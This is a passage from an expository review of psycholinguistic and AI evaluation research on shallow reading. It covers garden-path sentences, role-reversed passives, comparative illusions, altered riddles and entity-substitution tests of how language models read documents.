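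The effect doesn't appear with all materials. In *Change detection*, people read pairs of sentences in which a word such as "flower" could become "plant", "rose" or "prince". Those who read both sentences in English noticed nearly all the changes, whatever the condition. If the text is too short or the task too easy, the test can't distinguish careful readers from careless ones.

A person taking this test has to compare the second passage with a memory of the first, but a language model given both in one prompt can compare them directly, so the test becomes one of proofreading. To find out whether one word changed how the model read the text, an evaluator should show it each version in a separate session and compare the answers.

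### Error-finding tests on language models

In *ContraDoc* (2024), Li, Raheja and Kumar collected documents that contradict themselves. GPT-4 was the best of the four models they tested and could outperform people, but it was still unreliable. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended this work, using 449 of the documents with an inconsistency and 442 without one, averaging about 38 sentences each. A model has to decide whether a document is inconsistent and, if it is, list the offending sentences.

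The second part matters because a model can answer "yes" for the wrong reason. Tan and colleagues measure how often its list includes every offending sentence, which they call the evidence hit rate. This is the product of two other rates:

evidence hit rate = share of inconsistent documents flagged × share of those flagged documents in which the list is complete

For example, a model that flags 80% of the inconsistent documents and gives a complete list for three-quarters of those has a hit rate of 60%. An evaluator who counted only the flags would report 80%. But a model that listed every sentence in every document would have a perfect hit rate, so the paper also measures precision, the share of listed sentences that are inconsistent.

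Tan and colleagues also tried a method that removes the sentences a model has listed and asks it again, repeating this until it finds nothing more. The model then reviews its combined list. Across the two models tested, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2, this method did best overall at extracting the right sentences. No method was clearly best at deciding whether a document was inconsistent. When Llama had to criticise its own answers, it raised far fewer false alarms but missed many more contradictions, so its judgment hadn't necessarily improved.

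In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?*, He, Gu and colleagues (2026) planted 4,123 errors in 973 financial documents, most of them in Chinese. Some errors, such as misused technical terms, require outside knowledge to detect. The paper's category of financial reasoning errors is the closest to this section's subject. It includes conflicts between parts of a document, as when the text gives growth as 10.9% but a table shows 5.7%. It also includes calculation errors, so it does not test contradiction alone.

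The table below shows the results for these reasoning errors. F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns, so it is high only if both are high.

| Reviewer | Errors found | Reports that were correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 85% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 28% | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B, with reasoning | 23% | 41% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B, without reasoning | 17% | 16% | 17% |

GPT-4o found more of the errors than people did, but most of what it reported was wrong. People missed more than half of the errors but were usually right about the ones they reported. Which reviewer is better depends on how harmful a false alarm is. The scoring was strict because reviewers also had to classify each error correctly. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it generated the errors, although experts checked them.

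F1 fell from about 40% to 17% as document length grew from 2,500 to 50,200 words. This resembles the effect of the extra paragraphs on students in 1982, but the cause could be different, because a model has more text to search in a long document, whereas the students' contradictions were always in the last two sentences.

It can be hard to keep outside knowledge out of such a test, as clinical notes show. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including GPT-5, on notes with planted medical errors. One note gives a diagnosis of aortic stenosis based on a sign that points to a different heart condition. The sign and the diagnosis are in the same sentence, but only a reader who knows some medicine can see that they conflict. With instructions alone, the models often missed errors. Adding ten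 random examples to the prompt helped them find more errors but also increased false alarms. Choosing examples similar to the note reduced the false alarms.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives a model an original text and a copy with parts removed, and asks it to list the missing parts. The texts include poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, reached an F1 score of only 69.6%, although the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper suggests that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of its input, because a gap contains nothing to attend to.

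Most of the models in these tests date from 2024 or 2025. Current models may detect the same errors easily, so a new test would probably need harder documents.

### Meeting the error during another task

In all of these tests, the model's assigned task is to find something wrong or missing. But someone who gives a model a contract usually wants an answer to a question about it, and may not suspect that two clauses conflict. The model then has to detect the conflict while answering that question.

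In the incidental tests that Bohan describes, people read a text normally and report anything odd only afterwards. This works because they no longer have the text in front of them. It works less well for a model, which can still search the whole document when it gets the follow-up question. Researchers therefore have to judge from the model's first answer whether the contradiction made a difference.

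One way to do this is to ask a question whose answer depends on the contradictory sentences. Suppose the maintenance report states that the pump failed on 2 March, and two later sentences, several pages apart, each give the date on which it returned to service. The evaluator writes four versions and asks how many days the pump was out of service:

| Earlier sentence | Later sentence | Good reply |
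|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9 March | 7 days |
| 23 March | 23 March | 21 days |
| 9 March | 23 March | the report gives two dates |
| 23 March | 9 March | the report gives two dates |

The two consistent versions show whether the model can find the dates and subtract them, and whether it reports contradictions where there are none. If it passes both but answers "7 days" to the third version and "21 days" to the fourth, it is relying on the earlier sentence. The opposite pattern means it is relying on the later one. With only one contradictory version, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the model was relying on the earlier sentence or the earlier date.

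The two dates must contradict each other. If the pump could have returned to service twice, both sentences might be true and a careful reader might not object. A reader might also take the later sentence as a correction. It helps to first ask a few people to look for the problem in the contradictory versions, to confirm that they see one. The prompt should also allow a reply other than a number, without hinting that the model may need it.

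As with distorted questions, the evaluator can then repeat the test with a warning that the report may contain errors. Asking the model only to find contradictions is a less exact comparison because it removes the question about days out of service. That question directs the model to the relevant sentences, so without it the model might do worse even though it has been told to look for contradictions.

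To test a one-word change, an evaluator needs only two versions of a passage. One version of a lease might say that the tenant "must" repaint the flat before leaving, and the other that the tenant "may". The evaluator asks several times about each version whether the tenant can leave without repainting, because a model's answers can vary even when the text doesn't. A model that always answers "no" has read shallowly, even though it gets half of the questions right.

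The question also determines how much detail the model needs. Suppose a story's character drinks cider in one version and beer in the other. Asking what the character drank can reveal whether the model registered the change, but asking whether the character drank alcohol can't, because the answer is "yes" either way. This is another form of the distinction between close and distant changes. An evaluator can make a test harder by choosing words that differ only slightly and asking a question that depends on the difference.

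## Questions about who did what to whom

A passage's meaning can change even when its main words stay the same. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" differ only in word order, so a reader who relied only on the words and on what dogs usually do would take both to mean that the dog bit the man. Psychologists test whether people read this way by using sentences whose grammar supports one answer while plausibility suggests another. People's wrong answers helped start the good-enough account. Researchers still disagree about what those answers show, because someone can understand a sentence correctly and then answer a question about it wrongly.

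### Garden-path sentences

A typical item is "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib", followed by "Did Anna dress the baby?" At first, "the baby" looks like the object of "dressed", but it has to be the subject of "played". "Dressed" then has no object, which in English means that Anna dressed herself, so the correct answer is "no". Someone who answers "yes" has kept the first interpretation even though the rest of the sentence rules it out.

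Christianson and colleagues (2001) asked questions like this after garden-path sentences and after unambiguous versions, such as "The baby played in the crib while Anna dressed". People did worse after the garden-path sentences. They understood that the baby played but still thought that Anna had dressed the baby, and the grammar doesn't allow both readings together. Patson and colleagues (2009) later asked people to paraphrase such sentences and often got answers like "The boy washed the dog and the dog barked", so the mistake doesn't depend on a question that suggests it.

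Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, reused 36 sets of sentences from the 2001 experiments and wrote 33 more. Each person saw one sentence, one word at a time, and had five seconds to answer one question. People correctly answered 95.4% of the simple questions, such as whether the deer ran into the woods in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". They correctly answered only 37.0% of the questions that targeted the misreading, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?"

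Not all of those errors come from the grammar. The same three researchers give separate figures for the hunting type of sentence in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025). People answered correctly 13.3% of the time after the garden-path version and only 19.1% of the time after "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which is not a garden-path sentence. If a man is hunting while a deer runs away, he is probably hunting the deer. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "not necessarily", although they score "no" as correct. A "yes" is therefore weak evidence that someone misread the sentence.

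Verbs like "dress" and "wash" make a better test because the grammar determines who was dressed or washed. With these verbs, people did better overall, and removing the trap clearly helped them. Plausibility had the largest effect in the study. People were much less likely to make a mistake when the sentence said that a child, rather than a deer, ran into the woods while the man hunted. But plausible inference can't explain every case, since Nakamura and Arai (2016) found that the first reading persisted in Japanese sentences that ruled out such an inference.

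Other experiments have tested whether readers ever work out the correct structure. Slattery and colleagues (2013) tracked people's eyes as they read sentences like one that began "After the bank manager telephoned David's mother grew worried and gave himself". The word "himself" clashes with "mother" only if the reader has made David's mother the subject of "grew worried". Readers slowed down at the clash, so they had built the right structure. But they also kept traces of their first, mistaken reading. After a sentence that began "While Frank dried off the truck", people had trouble with a following sentence in which Frank finished drying himself. They had less trouble when the first sentence mentioned grass instead of the truck, since people don't usually dry grass.

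Qian and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if people answer wrongly because they never revised their first reading, people who answer correctly should have spent longer at the word that forces a revision. They found no such difference, and brain recordings showed as much sign of revision before wrong answers as before right ones. They took this as evidence against the good-enough account. A defender of the account can point out that accuracy in their study also depended on how likely the misread event was, which suggests that people used plausibility as a shortcut, even if they also revised the grammar.

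Chromý (2022) tested whether garden paths cause one particular error or just make sentences hard. His Czech sentences seemed at first to describe boys chasing a dog and a cat, but the cat belonged to a separate clause about rodents. As expected, people made more mistakes on questions about the boys chasing the cat. They also made more mistakes on questions about events that readers would not have inferred at any point in the sentence. Chromý concluded that the sentences are difficult in general. Those who think garden paths cause a particular error can reply that a confused reader may accept several meanings at once, but that makes their account even harder to test.

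Slattery's result is the most informative of these because the same readers built the correct structure and still kept the misreading. This counts against the simple version of the good-enough account, in which people stop at the first reading that makes sense. It is still consistent with people revising the structure and being left with two ideas of what happened.

### Implausible passives

Ferreira (2003) played people sentences that were plausible or implausible, and that named the doer of the action first or second. After each sentence, a prompt asked for one detail, which was sometimes who did the action or who was on the receiving end. The accuracies below are approximate averages across three experiments:

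| Order | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| doer first, plausible or not | The man bit the dog | 96% |
| doer second, plausible | The man was bitten by the dog | 86% |
| doer second, implausible | The dog was bitten by the man | 72% |

Ferreira attributes these errors to a rule of thumb called the noun-verb-noun heuristic, in which people assume the first noun is the doer. Plausibility has a weaker influence, adding to the errors when word order is also misleading. In "The dog was bitten by the man", both suggest that the dog did the biting, and errors are about twice as common as in the plausible passive, "The man was bitten by the dog". Plausibility doesn't mislead people about "The man bit the dog", where word order supports the correct answer.

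People might also struggle with passives because they are less common than active sentences. Ferreira tested this with sentences like "It was the dog that bit the man", which are rare but put the doer first. People understood these as well as ordinary active sentences, so rarity alone doesn't explain the errors.

Bader and Meng (2018) found that German speakers made similar mistakes about who did what, but judged plausibility accurately for every type of sentence. Readers have to work out who bit whom to tell that "The dog was bitten by the man" is odd. Bader and Meng therefore argue that people understood the sentences and went wrong later, when they had to retrieve one noun from a fragile memory to answer the question.

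Gibson and colleagues (2013) found much lower error rates with ordinary yes/no questions. After "The girl was kicked by the ball", for instance, they asked whether the girl had kicked something. People misinterpreted passive sentences only about 2 to 4 percentage points more often than active ones.

In *Online representations of non-canonical sentences are more than good-enough*, Cutter, Paterson and Filik avoided asking questions about the critical sentences. Their 120 participants read, for example, "It was the king that was executed by the peasant", and then that either the peasant or the king rode home. Someone who had swapped the roles would find it strange for the peasant, rather than the king, to ride home. People instead read the last phrase more slowly when the king rode home, taking about 1.14 seconds compared with 1.01 seconds for the peasant. The times were almost the same when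 the first sentence was "It was the peasant that executed the king", so the passive hadn't misled them. The statistical evidence favoured no such effect by about 22 to 1.

Cutter and colleagues doubt one possible defence, that their participants read more carefully because they expected a second sentence. Ferreira's participants knew they would have to name the doer or the one acted on in a third of the trials, which should have made them at least as careful. The results also count against another possible defence, that readers left the roles undecided. If they had, the king's ride should have seemed less odd after the passive, and it didn't.

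An experiment in Turkish gives the defenders more support. In *When Men Bite Dogs*, Keleş and Dinçtopal Deniz (2025) had 26 people judge whether sentences described plausible events. People correctly called sentences about men biting dogs implausible 71% of the time when the sentences were active and 80% when they were passive. They judged the ordinary versions correctly at least 96% of the time. Plausibility judgments in German showed no such problem. But a man can bite a dog, so someone who answered "plausible" may have understood the sentence and used a generous standard. When the reversed event was impossible, such as an apron wearing a chef, people were right 99% of the time. The active sentences were also no easier than the passives, which a rule about the first noun wouldn't predict.

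The evidence on passives favours Bader and Meng. People make the errors Ferreira found, but how often depends heavily on the question, and they seem to have the right meaning available while reading. A wrong answer about roles doesn't by itself show that a person or a language model misread the sentence.

### Garden paths in language models

Amouyal and colleagues asked several families of language models their garden-path questions. The best, o1-preview, averaged 78%, which is far above the human score but low for a system that has access to the whole sentence while answering. Like people, the models did worse when the sentence had a garden-path structure and when the misreading was plausible. The larger models also resembled people more closely in which items were hard for them.

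Two other tasks tested whether the models were only reacting to the wording of the question. In the first, the models split each sentence into two statements. Nearly all of them got more than 90% right when the sentence did not invite a misreading, and did worse when it did. In the second, the image generator DALL-E 3 misread "While the boy washed the dog barked loudly" and drew a boy washing a dog, but it did not do so when the clauses were reversed. The misreading therefore also occurs in tasks with no yes/no question.

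The follow-up study tested 31 models on seven kinds of difficult sentence, four of them garden paths. The next table shows the results on those four for people and for GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort. The correct answer to each question is "no".

| Sentence and question | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Did the man hunt the deer? | 13.3% | 32% | 87% |
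| "The complex houses married soldiers." Are there complex houses? | 18.5% | 45% | 81% |
| "The policeman saw the lights were off." Did the policeman see the lights? | 29.7% | 45% | 92% |
| "The chef hired last month worked overtime." Did the chef hire someone? | 41.7% | 65% | 94% |

Reasoning removed most of GPT-5's errors, so its low-effort scores don't reflect a limit on what it can understand. But the smallest Qwen model scored 28 to 51 points lower on these sentences when it reasoned.

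At low effort, GPT-5 did no better on the hunting sentence when the clauses were reordered to remove the trap. It seems to have inferred, as most people do, that the man was hunting the deer, rather than being misled by the grammar. It did better without the trap on the other three types of sentence, so the grammar probably did cause some errors on those.

The scoring also favours a model that tends to answer "no". A model that always answered "no" would score 100%, and one that guessed at random would score about 50%. A version of Llama with 11 billion parameters averaged 65.7% on the garden paths, against 46.8% for GPT-5 at low effort, which therefore doesn't show that Llama understood the sentences better. To tell understanding from a tendency to answer "no", an evaluator needs similar questions to which the answer is "yes". The comparison with people also needs care, because people couldn't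 look back at the sentence and the researchers counted their late answers as wrong.

GPT-5 scored 93.7% on the other three kinds of sentence, even at low effort. One kind nests clauses inside each other, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Amouyal and colleagues suggest that such sentences strain human memory more than a model's, whereas a garden path requires the reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They haven't yet tested this explanation.

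### Role reversal in language models

An earlier study, *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?* (Asami and Sugawara, 2024), looked for good-enough processing in BERT, a small model that predates chatbots. Its dataset has 7,680 items built from eight sentence constructions. Half the items swap a living and a non-living noun, so that "The boy kicked the ball" becomes "The ball kicked the boy". Some items add one or two unrelated clauses to burden memory. The model had to decide whether a second sentence followed from the first, and people answered an equivalent yes/no question.

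People answered 86.6% of the questions correctly. Plausibility hardly mattered, with 87.9% correct on plausible items and 85.4% on implausible ones. A tendency to say "yes" made a much larger difference. People were right 96.7% of the time when the correct answer was "yes", but only 76.5% when it was "no". Asami and Sugawara suggest that people remembered the words but not how they fitted together, and so said "yes" when the words matched.

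The full BERT model gave the same answer as the majority of people on 74.3% of items. Several versions with fewer layers did nearly as well, so Asami and Sugawara conclude that a shallow model can learn good-enough processing. But always answering "yes" would have matched people on about 60% of items, and roughly half of the 24 versions they tested did no better. People's answers also showed hardly any plausibility effect for the models to reproduce.

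BERT's errors looked different from people's. When the correct answer was "no", it got 43.5% of passives right, compared with 85.6% for people. On constructions with three nouns, such as "The boy gave the girl the apple", it got 7.0% right, while people got 66.0%. Training it on 800 more examples like these raised its agreement with people to 84.3%, which suggests it had lacked relevant training data.

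Other studies measure a model's expectations and not its answers. The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word in its context:

surprisal of a word = −log P(word | the words before it)

*A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) found that surprisal rose less when two nouns swapped roles than when a different noun replaced one of them. The swap had no effect on surprisal in the smallest version of GPT-2. The models probably relied more on individual words than on the relations between them. A model might therefore pass a test that replaces a word, like the "must" and "may" test on a lease, but fail one that reverses roles.

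Keleş and Dinçtopal Deniz measured surprisal in three Turkish models and checked which noun each model attended to from the Turkish word for "by". In sentences with reversed roles, two GPT-2 models shifted some attention towards the wrong noun, while a larger Llama model's attention was steadier. They conclude that the GPT-2 models relied more on plausibility than people did. That goes further than the evidence, because the models never answered a question about who did what, and a model that interpreted "the man bit the dog" correctly should still assign it high surprisal.

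Ignoring plausibility isn't always a sign of careful reading either. Karakaş (2026), in *Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning*, used Turkish sentences with two grammatical readings, so readers have to use plausibility to choose between them. He concludes that people manage this but language models do not.

### Sentences that seem to make sense

A comparative illusion is a sentence such as "More people have been to Russia than I have". It sounds fine until you try to say what it means, because it gives nothing to compare the number of people with. Two papers tested language models on such sentences and reached different conclusions.

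Zhang, Gibson and Davis (2023), in *Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Their tests included two other illusions. One is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which people take to mean that we should treat every head injury, though it literally means that we should ignore them all. The other is a misplaced "ever", as in "The hunter who no villager trusted will ever shoot a bear".

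Zhang and colleagues used two measures, the surprisal of a key word and a score based on average surprisal across the whole sentence. If a model has the illusion, the odd sentence should score higher for acceptability than a clearly bad one. For the comparative and head-injury illusions, this happened in only two of the eight combinations of model and measure. For the "ever" illusion, all four models showed the effect on the key word, but none did on the whole sentence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no model was consistently human-like. They also acknowledge that probabilities are indirect evidence of how a model interprets a sentence.

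Cong and Rayz (2025), in *Language models demonstrate the good-enough processing seen in humans*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate sentences from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (fully acceptable). They compared its ratings with approximate human averages from an earlier study:

| Sentence | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| More Brazilians made sandwiches than Americans did (normal) | 6.5 | 5.55 |
| … than the Americans did (strong illusion) | 5.5 | 5.50 |
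| … than the American did (weak illusion) | 4.5 | 5.10 |

The average ratings put the sentence types in the same order for people and the model, but people's averages span two points and the model's span less than half a point. Each type seems to have had 20 sentences. If so, changing the rating of one sentence by one point would account for the model's gap between normal sentences and strong illusions. GPT-4o-mini may have been fooled by the strong illusions, but these ratings can't show that it distinguished them from normal sentences the way people do.

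Cong and Rayz also asked people and the model who made fewer sandwiches, with "Americans", "The Americans", "The American" and "None of the above" as options. Both usually chose the phrase that appeared in the sentence. Cong and Rayz treat this as a sign of shallow processing, since a reader who had repaired the sentence should have chosen "Americans". But a careful reader might also choose the phrase that appeared, which was the right answer for the normal sentences. Both rarely chose "None of the above", which is better evidence that neither people nor the model rejected the illusions.

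Cong and Rayz found that the models' surprisal didn't follow the human order. At the word "did", it was lower for the strong illusions than for normal sentences. The two papers' probability results are therefore more alike than their conclusions, and the claim of human likeness is based mainly on one small model's answers to prompts.

To support a claim of good-enough processing, a test should show that a model can handle the grammar but gives a plausible wrong answer when grammar and plausibility conflict. The garden-path studies come closest, especially where the model does better once the ambiguity is removed and draws or paraphrases the misreading. The ratings and surprisal studies don't show which meaning a model arrived at.

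### Planting a reversed sentence in a document

Role reversal is the most useful of these designs for testing whether a model reads the evidence it is given. An evaluator can reverse the roles in one event in a document and ask a question that a model relying on plausibility alone would get wrong. For example, the evaluator could invent a report on a school sailing trip that mentions a rescue, write four versions of it, and ask of each, "Who needed rescuing?"

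| Sentence in the report | Correct answer | Answer from plausibility alone | Answer if the first noun is the doer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instructor rescued the pupil. | pupil | pupil | pupil |
| The pupil was rescued by the instructor. | pupil | pupil | instructor |
| The pupil rescued the instructor. | instructor | pupil | instructor |
| The instructor was rescued by the pupil. | instructor | pupil | pupil |

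A model that always answers "the pupil" gets half the versions right while ignoring the grammar. A model that fails only on the passives is probably using word order. Both shortcuts give the wrong answer in the last version, which corresponds to the sentences Ferreira's listeners found hardest. The rest of the report must not reveal who rescued whom, for instance by mentioning that the pupil received a medal.

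The evaluator should first confirm that one order is more plausible than the other. Cutter and colleagues had people rate both orders from 1 to 7 and kept the items whose two ratings differed widely. The average was about 6.8 for the plausible order and 1.7 for the other. The evaluator can also ask the model, without showing it the report, whether an instructor or a pupil is more likely to need rescuing. If its answers favor neither, the item can't test whether plausibility overrides the text.

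The reversed event should be unusual but possible, such as a pupil rescuing an instructor. A reader who sees an impossible event, as in "The ball kicked the boy", has good reason to suspect a slip and correct it. An open question is safer than a yes/no question because it doesn't reward a habit of agreeing or disagreeing. If the evaluator uses yes/no questions, each version needs two, one asking whether the instructor rescued the pupil and the other whether the pupil rescued the instructor.

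Garden-path sentences are harder to plant in a text. Writers usually put a comma after the opening clause, which removes the ambiguity, and a sentence without one may look like a typing error. An evaluator who wants to use them should choose verbs like "dress", or accept "the text doesn't say" as the right answer for verbs like "hunt".

Strong models may find a single reversed sentence easy, so it helps to add other people and events around the sentence. In Asami and Sugawara's dataset, two extra clauses lowered people's accuracy from 92.8% to 80.9% and BERT's from 74.1% to 65.1%. A more realistic test would use a loan agreement, which might state among many other terms that "the borrower shall be compensated by the lender for early repayment", although normally the borrower pays. A model that answers "the borrower" when asked who pays has given the usual arrangement instead of the one in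 the contract.

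## Documents that depart from what the model remembers

A model that assumes borrowers pay lenders is relying on a general expectation about loans. It may also have specific memories, such as the wording of a famous riddle or the name of a film's director. To test whether a model relies on such a memory, an evaluator can change a few words of a familiar text, or replace a remembered fact in a document, and then ask about the changed detail. The evaluator knows in advance what the model will answer if it relies on memory.

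### Altered riddles and puzzles

Fascendini and colleagues made their 30 pairs by taking riddles from the internet and changing a few words so that the plain answer became the right one. One riddle asks how three girls can share an umbrella on the way to school without getting wet, and the answer is that it isn't raining. In the altered version it is raining, but the girls have three umbrellas. Each of the nine models answered every item ten times and gave a one-sentence explanation. All of them did worse on the altered riddles, but some coped much better than others:

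| Model | Riddles recalled almost word for word | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |

The recall figures come from a separate test, in which the researchers gave each model the first 40% of a riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. The more closely models had memorised a riddle by this measure, the worse they did on its altered version. In 90.8% of the wrong answers to altered riddles, the model had looked for a trick where there was none.

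Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, though. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of the riddles, but Gemini solved more than twice as many of the altered ones. Evidently, a model can recall the original riddle and still respond to the changed words.

A low score on altered puzzles might also mean that the new versions are hard. To test for this, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, made small edits to 97 well-known logic puzzles that made them trivially easy. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver has to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, but proving it takes some mathematics. The altered puzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so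 they can all become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one.

All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions. OpenAI's o3 fell the least, from 87.6% to 74.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell the most, from 79.4% to 17.5%. The researchers then rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting and the same logic. The chameleons, for instance, became football fans who change teams. All nine models tested on the rewritten puzzles scored higher than on the easy puzzles in their familiar wording, by 5 to 19 percentage points. Part of the difficulty therefore came from the resemblance to a famous puzzle. Without the rewritten versions, an evaluator couldn't tell whether a model was misled by that resemblance or was unable to solve the problem.

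A model can make the same mistake and still give the right answer. OpenAI's o1 correctly replied that the chameleons could all become one colour, but it adapted its proof from the original puzzle and missed that the purple and yellow ones could pair off. Malek and colleagues found leftovers from the original puzzles in 38 of o1's 97 solutions, and six of those 38 reached the right answer.

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested models on 25 puzzles and 149 altered versions. The leading models were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the altered ones. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped but did not close the gap. When a model gave an unexpected but logically valid answer, the researchers reworded the puzzle to rule that answer out, a precaution other test writers could copy.

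Newer models still make such mistakes. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) includes an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant normally does best to switch doors. In the altered version the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching.

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) altered linguistics olympiad puzzles, in which the solver works out the rules of an unfamiliar language from translated examples. Language models gave some answers that could not have come from the altered examples. The models may have memorised the published solutions or guessed from languages they know better, and the study doesn't separate these explanations.

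### Why people and models fail in opposite directions

People, unlike the models, did better on the altered riddles than on the genuine ones. Fascendini and colleagues attribute this to a preference for literal readings, which take less effort than inventing a new interpretation. Models tend to look for a trick, presumably because most of the riddles in their training data had one. Both groups looked for a trick less often when the riddles were altered, but the drop was larger for people (from 63.3% of riddles to 11.6%) than for models (from 82.7% to 49.7%).

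But the people and the models did not start with the same knowledge. The researchers excluded any trial in which a person already knew the riddle (eight of 600), but made no such exclusion for the models, whose training data included many of the riddles. The models could therefore often recall the trick in a genuine riddle, while people had to work it out. When a riddle was altered, the remembered answer could mislead the models, but most of the people had no such answer in mind. This unequal familiarity could account for much of the reversal. Finding out would require testing people who know the riddles well.

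People asked the Moses question have a strong memory of the story of the ark, and they answer "two" as though the name were right. Someone who had learned the cowboy riddle by heart might likewise say that Friday was the horse, even after the riddle had been changed so that the cowboy left on Monday. This is only a guess, but it would explain both results without assuming that people generally read more closely than models.

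Not every wrong answer to an altered riddle is necessarily a mistake in reading. If a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Monday, there is nothing to explain. A model asked how this is possible might reasonably assume that the user misremembered the riddle, and answer the version they had in mind. Fascendini and colleagues consider a related objection, that it is rational to expect a trick in anything that looks like a riddle. They reply that the models still fail to evaluate whether the content calls for a trick. Their reply goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a model could evaluate the content, find no trick, and conclude that the user had made a mistake.

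### Conditions that a model notices and overrides

In some cases the written reasoning shows that the model detected the change. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined how models reasoned about altered logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems. One item is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, a puzzle about how fast a breeding pair multiplies. In the altered version the pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never changes. A reasoning model interpreted this as temporary infertility and calculated the usual growth. Another item stated outright that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model treated this statement as a typing error.

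The researchers had another language model judge whether the early part of the reasoning reflected the changed condition. They could then look at accuracy in only those runs where the model had apparently understood it. These are the results for one model, Qwen3-32B, on 80 altered puzzles:

| Extended reasoning | Runs that registered the condition | Correct answers among those runs |
|---|---|---|
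| off | 84% | 74% |
| on | 96% | 38% |

With reasoning on, Qwen noticed the condition more often but was much less likely to act on it. Other reasoning models also did worse on the altered puzzles than their counterparts without extended reasoning, although the difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash was less than a percentage point. Hints, such as a statement that the problem contained no typos, raised Qwen's accuracy on altered competition problems from 33% to between 38% and 45%.

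Qwen's errors resemble noisy-channel inference, but treating the odd condition as a slip fails here because the writer meant it.

It isn't clear that extended reasoning generally makes this worse. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models did better than others on their easy puzzles, but they compared different models, whereas Jang and colleagues tested several models with reasoning switched on and off. In the 2026 study of probability puzzles, the weakest models ran without written reasoning. It therefore makes sense to test a model both with and without reasoning.

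### Replacing a fact in a document

For documents, the usual way to create a conflict with memory is entity substitution, which means replacing a name or other specific item with another of the same kind. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, automated the procedure. One of their questions asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. It works like this:

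1. Take a question and a passage that contains the answer. The answer must be a person, place, organisation, date or number. Here it is Germany.
2. Confirm that the model answers correctly when it has the original passage.
3. Pick a replacement of the same type from the answers to other questions, such as Taiwan.
4. Replace every mention of Germany in the passage with Taiwan.
5. Ask the question again with the new passage, and record whether the model answers "Germany", "Taiwan" or something else.

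They summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + replacement answers)

The formula leaves out answers that are neither the original nor the replacement, and there can be many of them. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the replacement 50% and something else 30%, its ratio is 20 ÷ 70, or 29%. In one example, the passage was altered so that the name "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile". The model answered "the oiled bird" instead of "Chile" or the original answer, "The Crazy Chicken".

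A low ratio can also mislead. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may never have known the original answer to some of the questions with the lowest ratios. The second step doesn't rule this out, because the model may be reading the answer in the original passage, so a closed-book check is still necessary.

The altered passages themselves cause some wrong answers. When people looked for the answers, they marked the intended one 82% of the time in the altered passages and 91% of the time in the originals. Longpre and colleagues also tried replacing a name with another name for the same person, so that Saint Peter became Simon Peter. This change doesn't conflict with what the model remembers, but the model still gave an answer that matched neither name at least 15% of the time. Without this control, an evaluator might attribute errors to memory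 when the edit itself caused them.

The main model was T5, an early language model trained on a large set of questions. Its memorisation ratio was 29.5% on those questions. On new questions, the ratio was 27.1% if the answer had appeared in the training set and 1.5% if it had not. It was 9.3% on a separate collection of questions based on news articles. The ratio rose with model size, reaching at least 50% for the largest versions on familiar material.

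Jeripity Venkata says this study showed that models kept the remembered answer about 47% of the time. The text of the 2021 paper gives no such overall figure, and the ratios vary so much between question sets that an average would mean little.

T5 may also have learned to ignore passages because those retrieved for its training by a search system did not always contain the answer. The worse the retrieval was in training, the more often T5 later gave the original answer. Adding altered passages to the training data largely corrected this, lowering the ratio on familiar questions from 29.5% to 2.6%. It also raised accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers by about 7 percentage points.

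### Passages written to support the wrong answer

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that models resist these passages because replacing single words leaves clues. In one example, substitution produced a sentence in which London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. When asked for the capital, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C."

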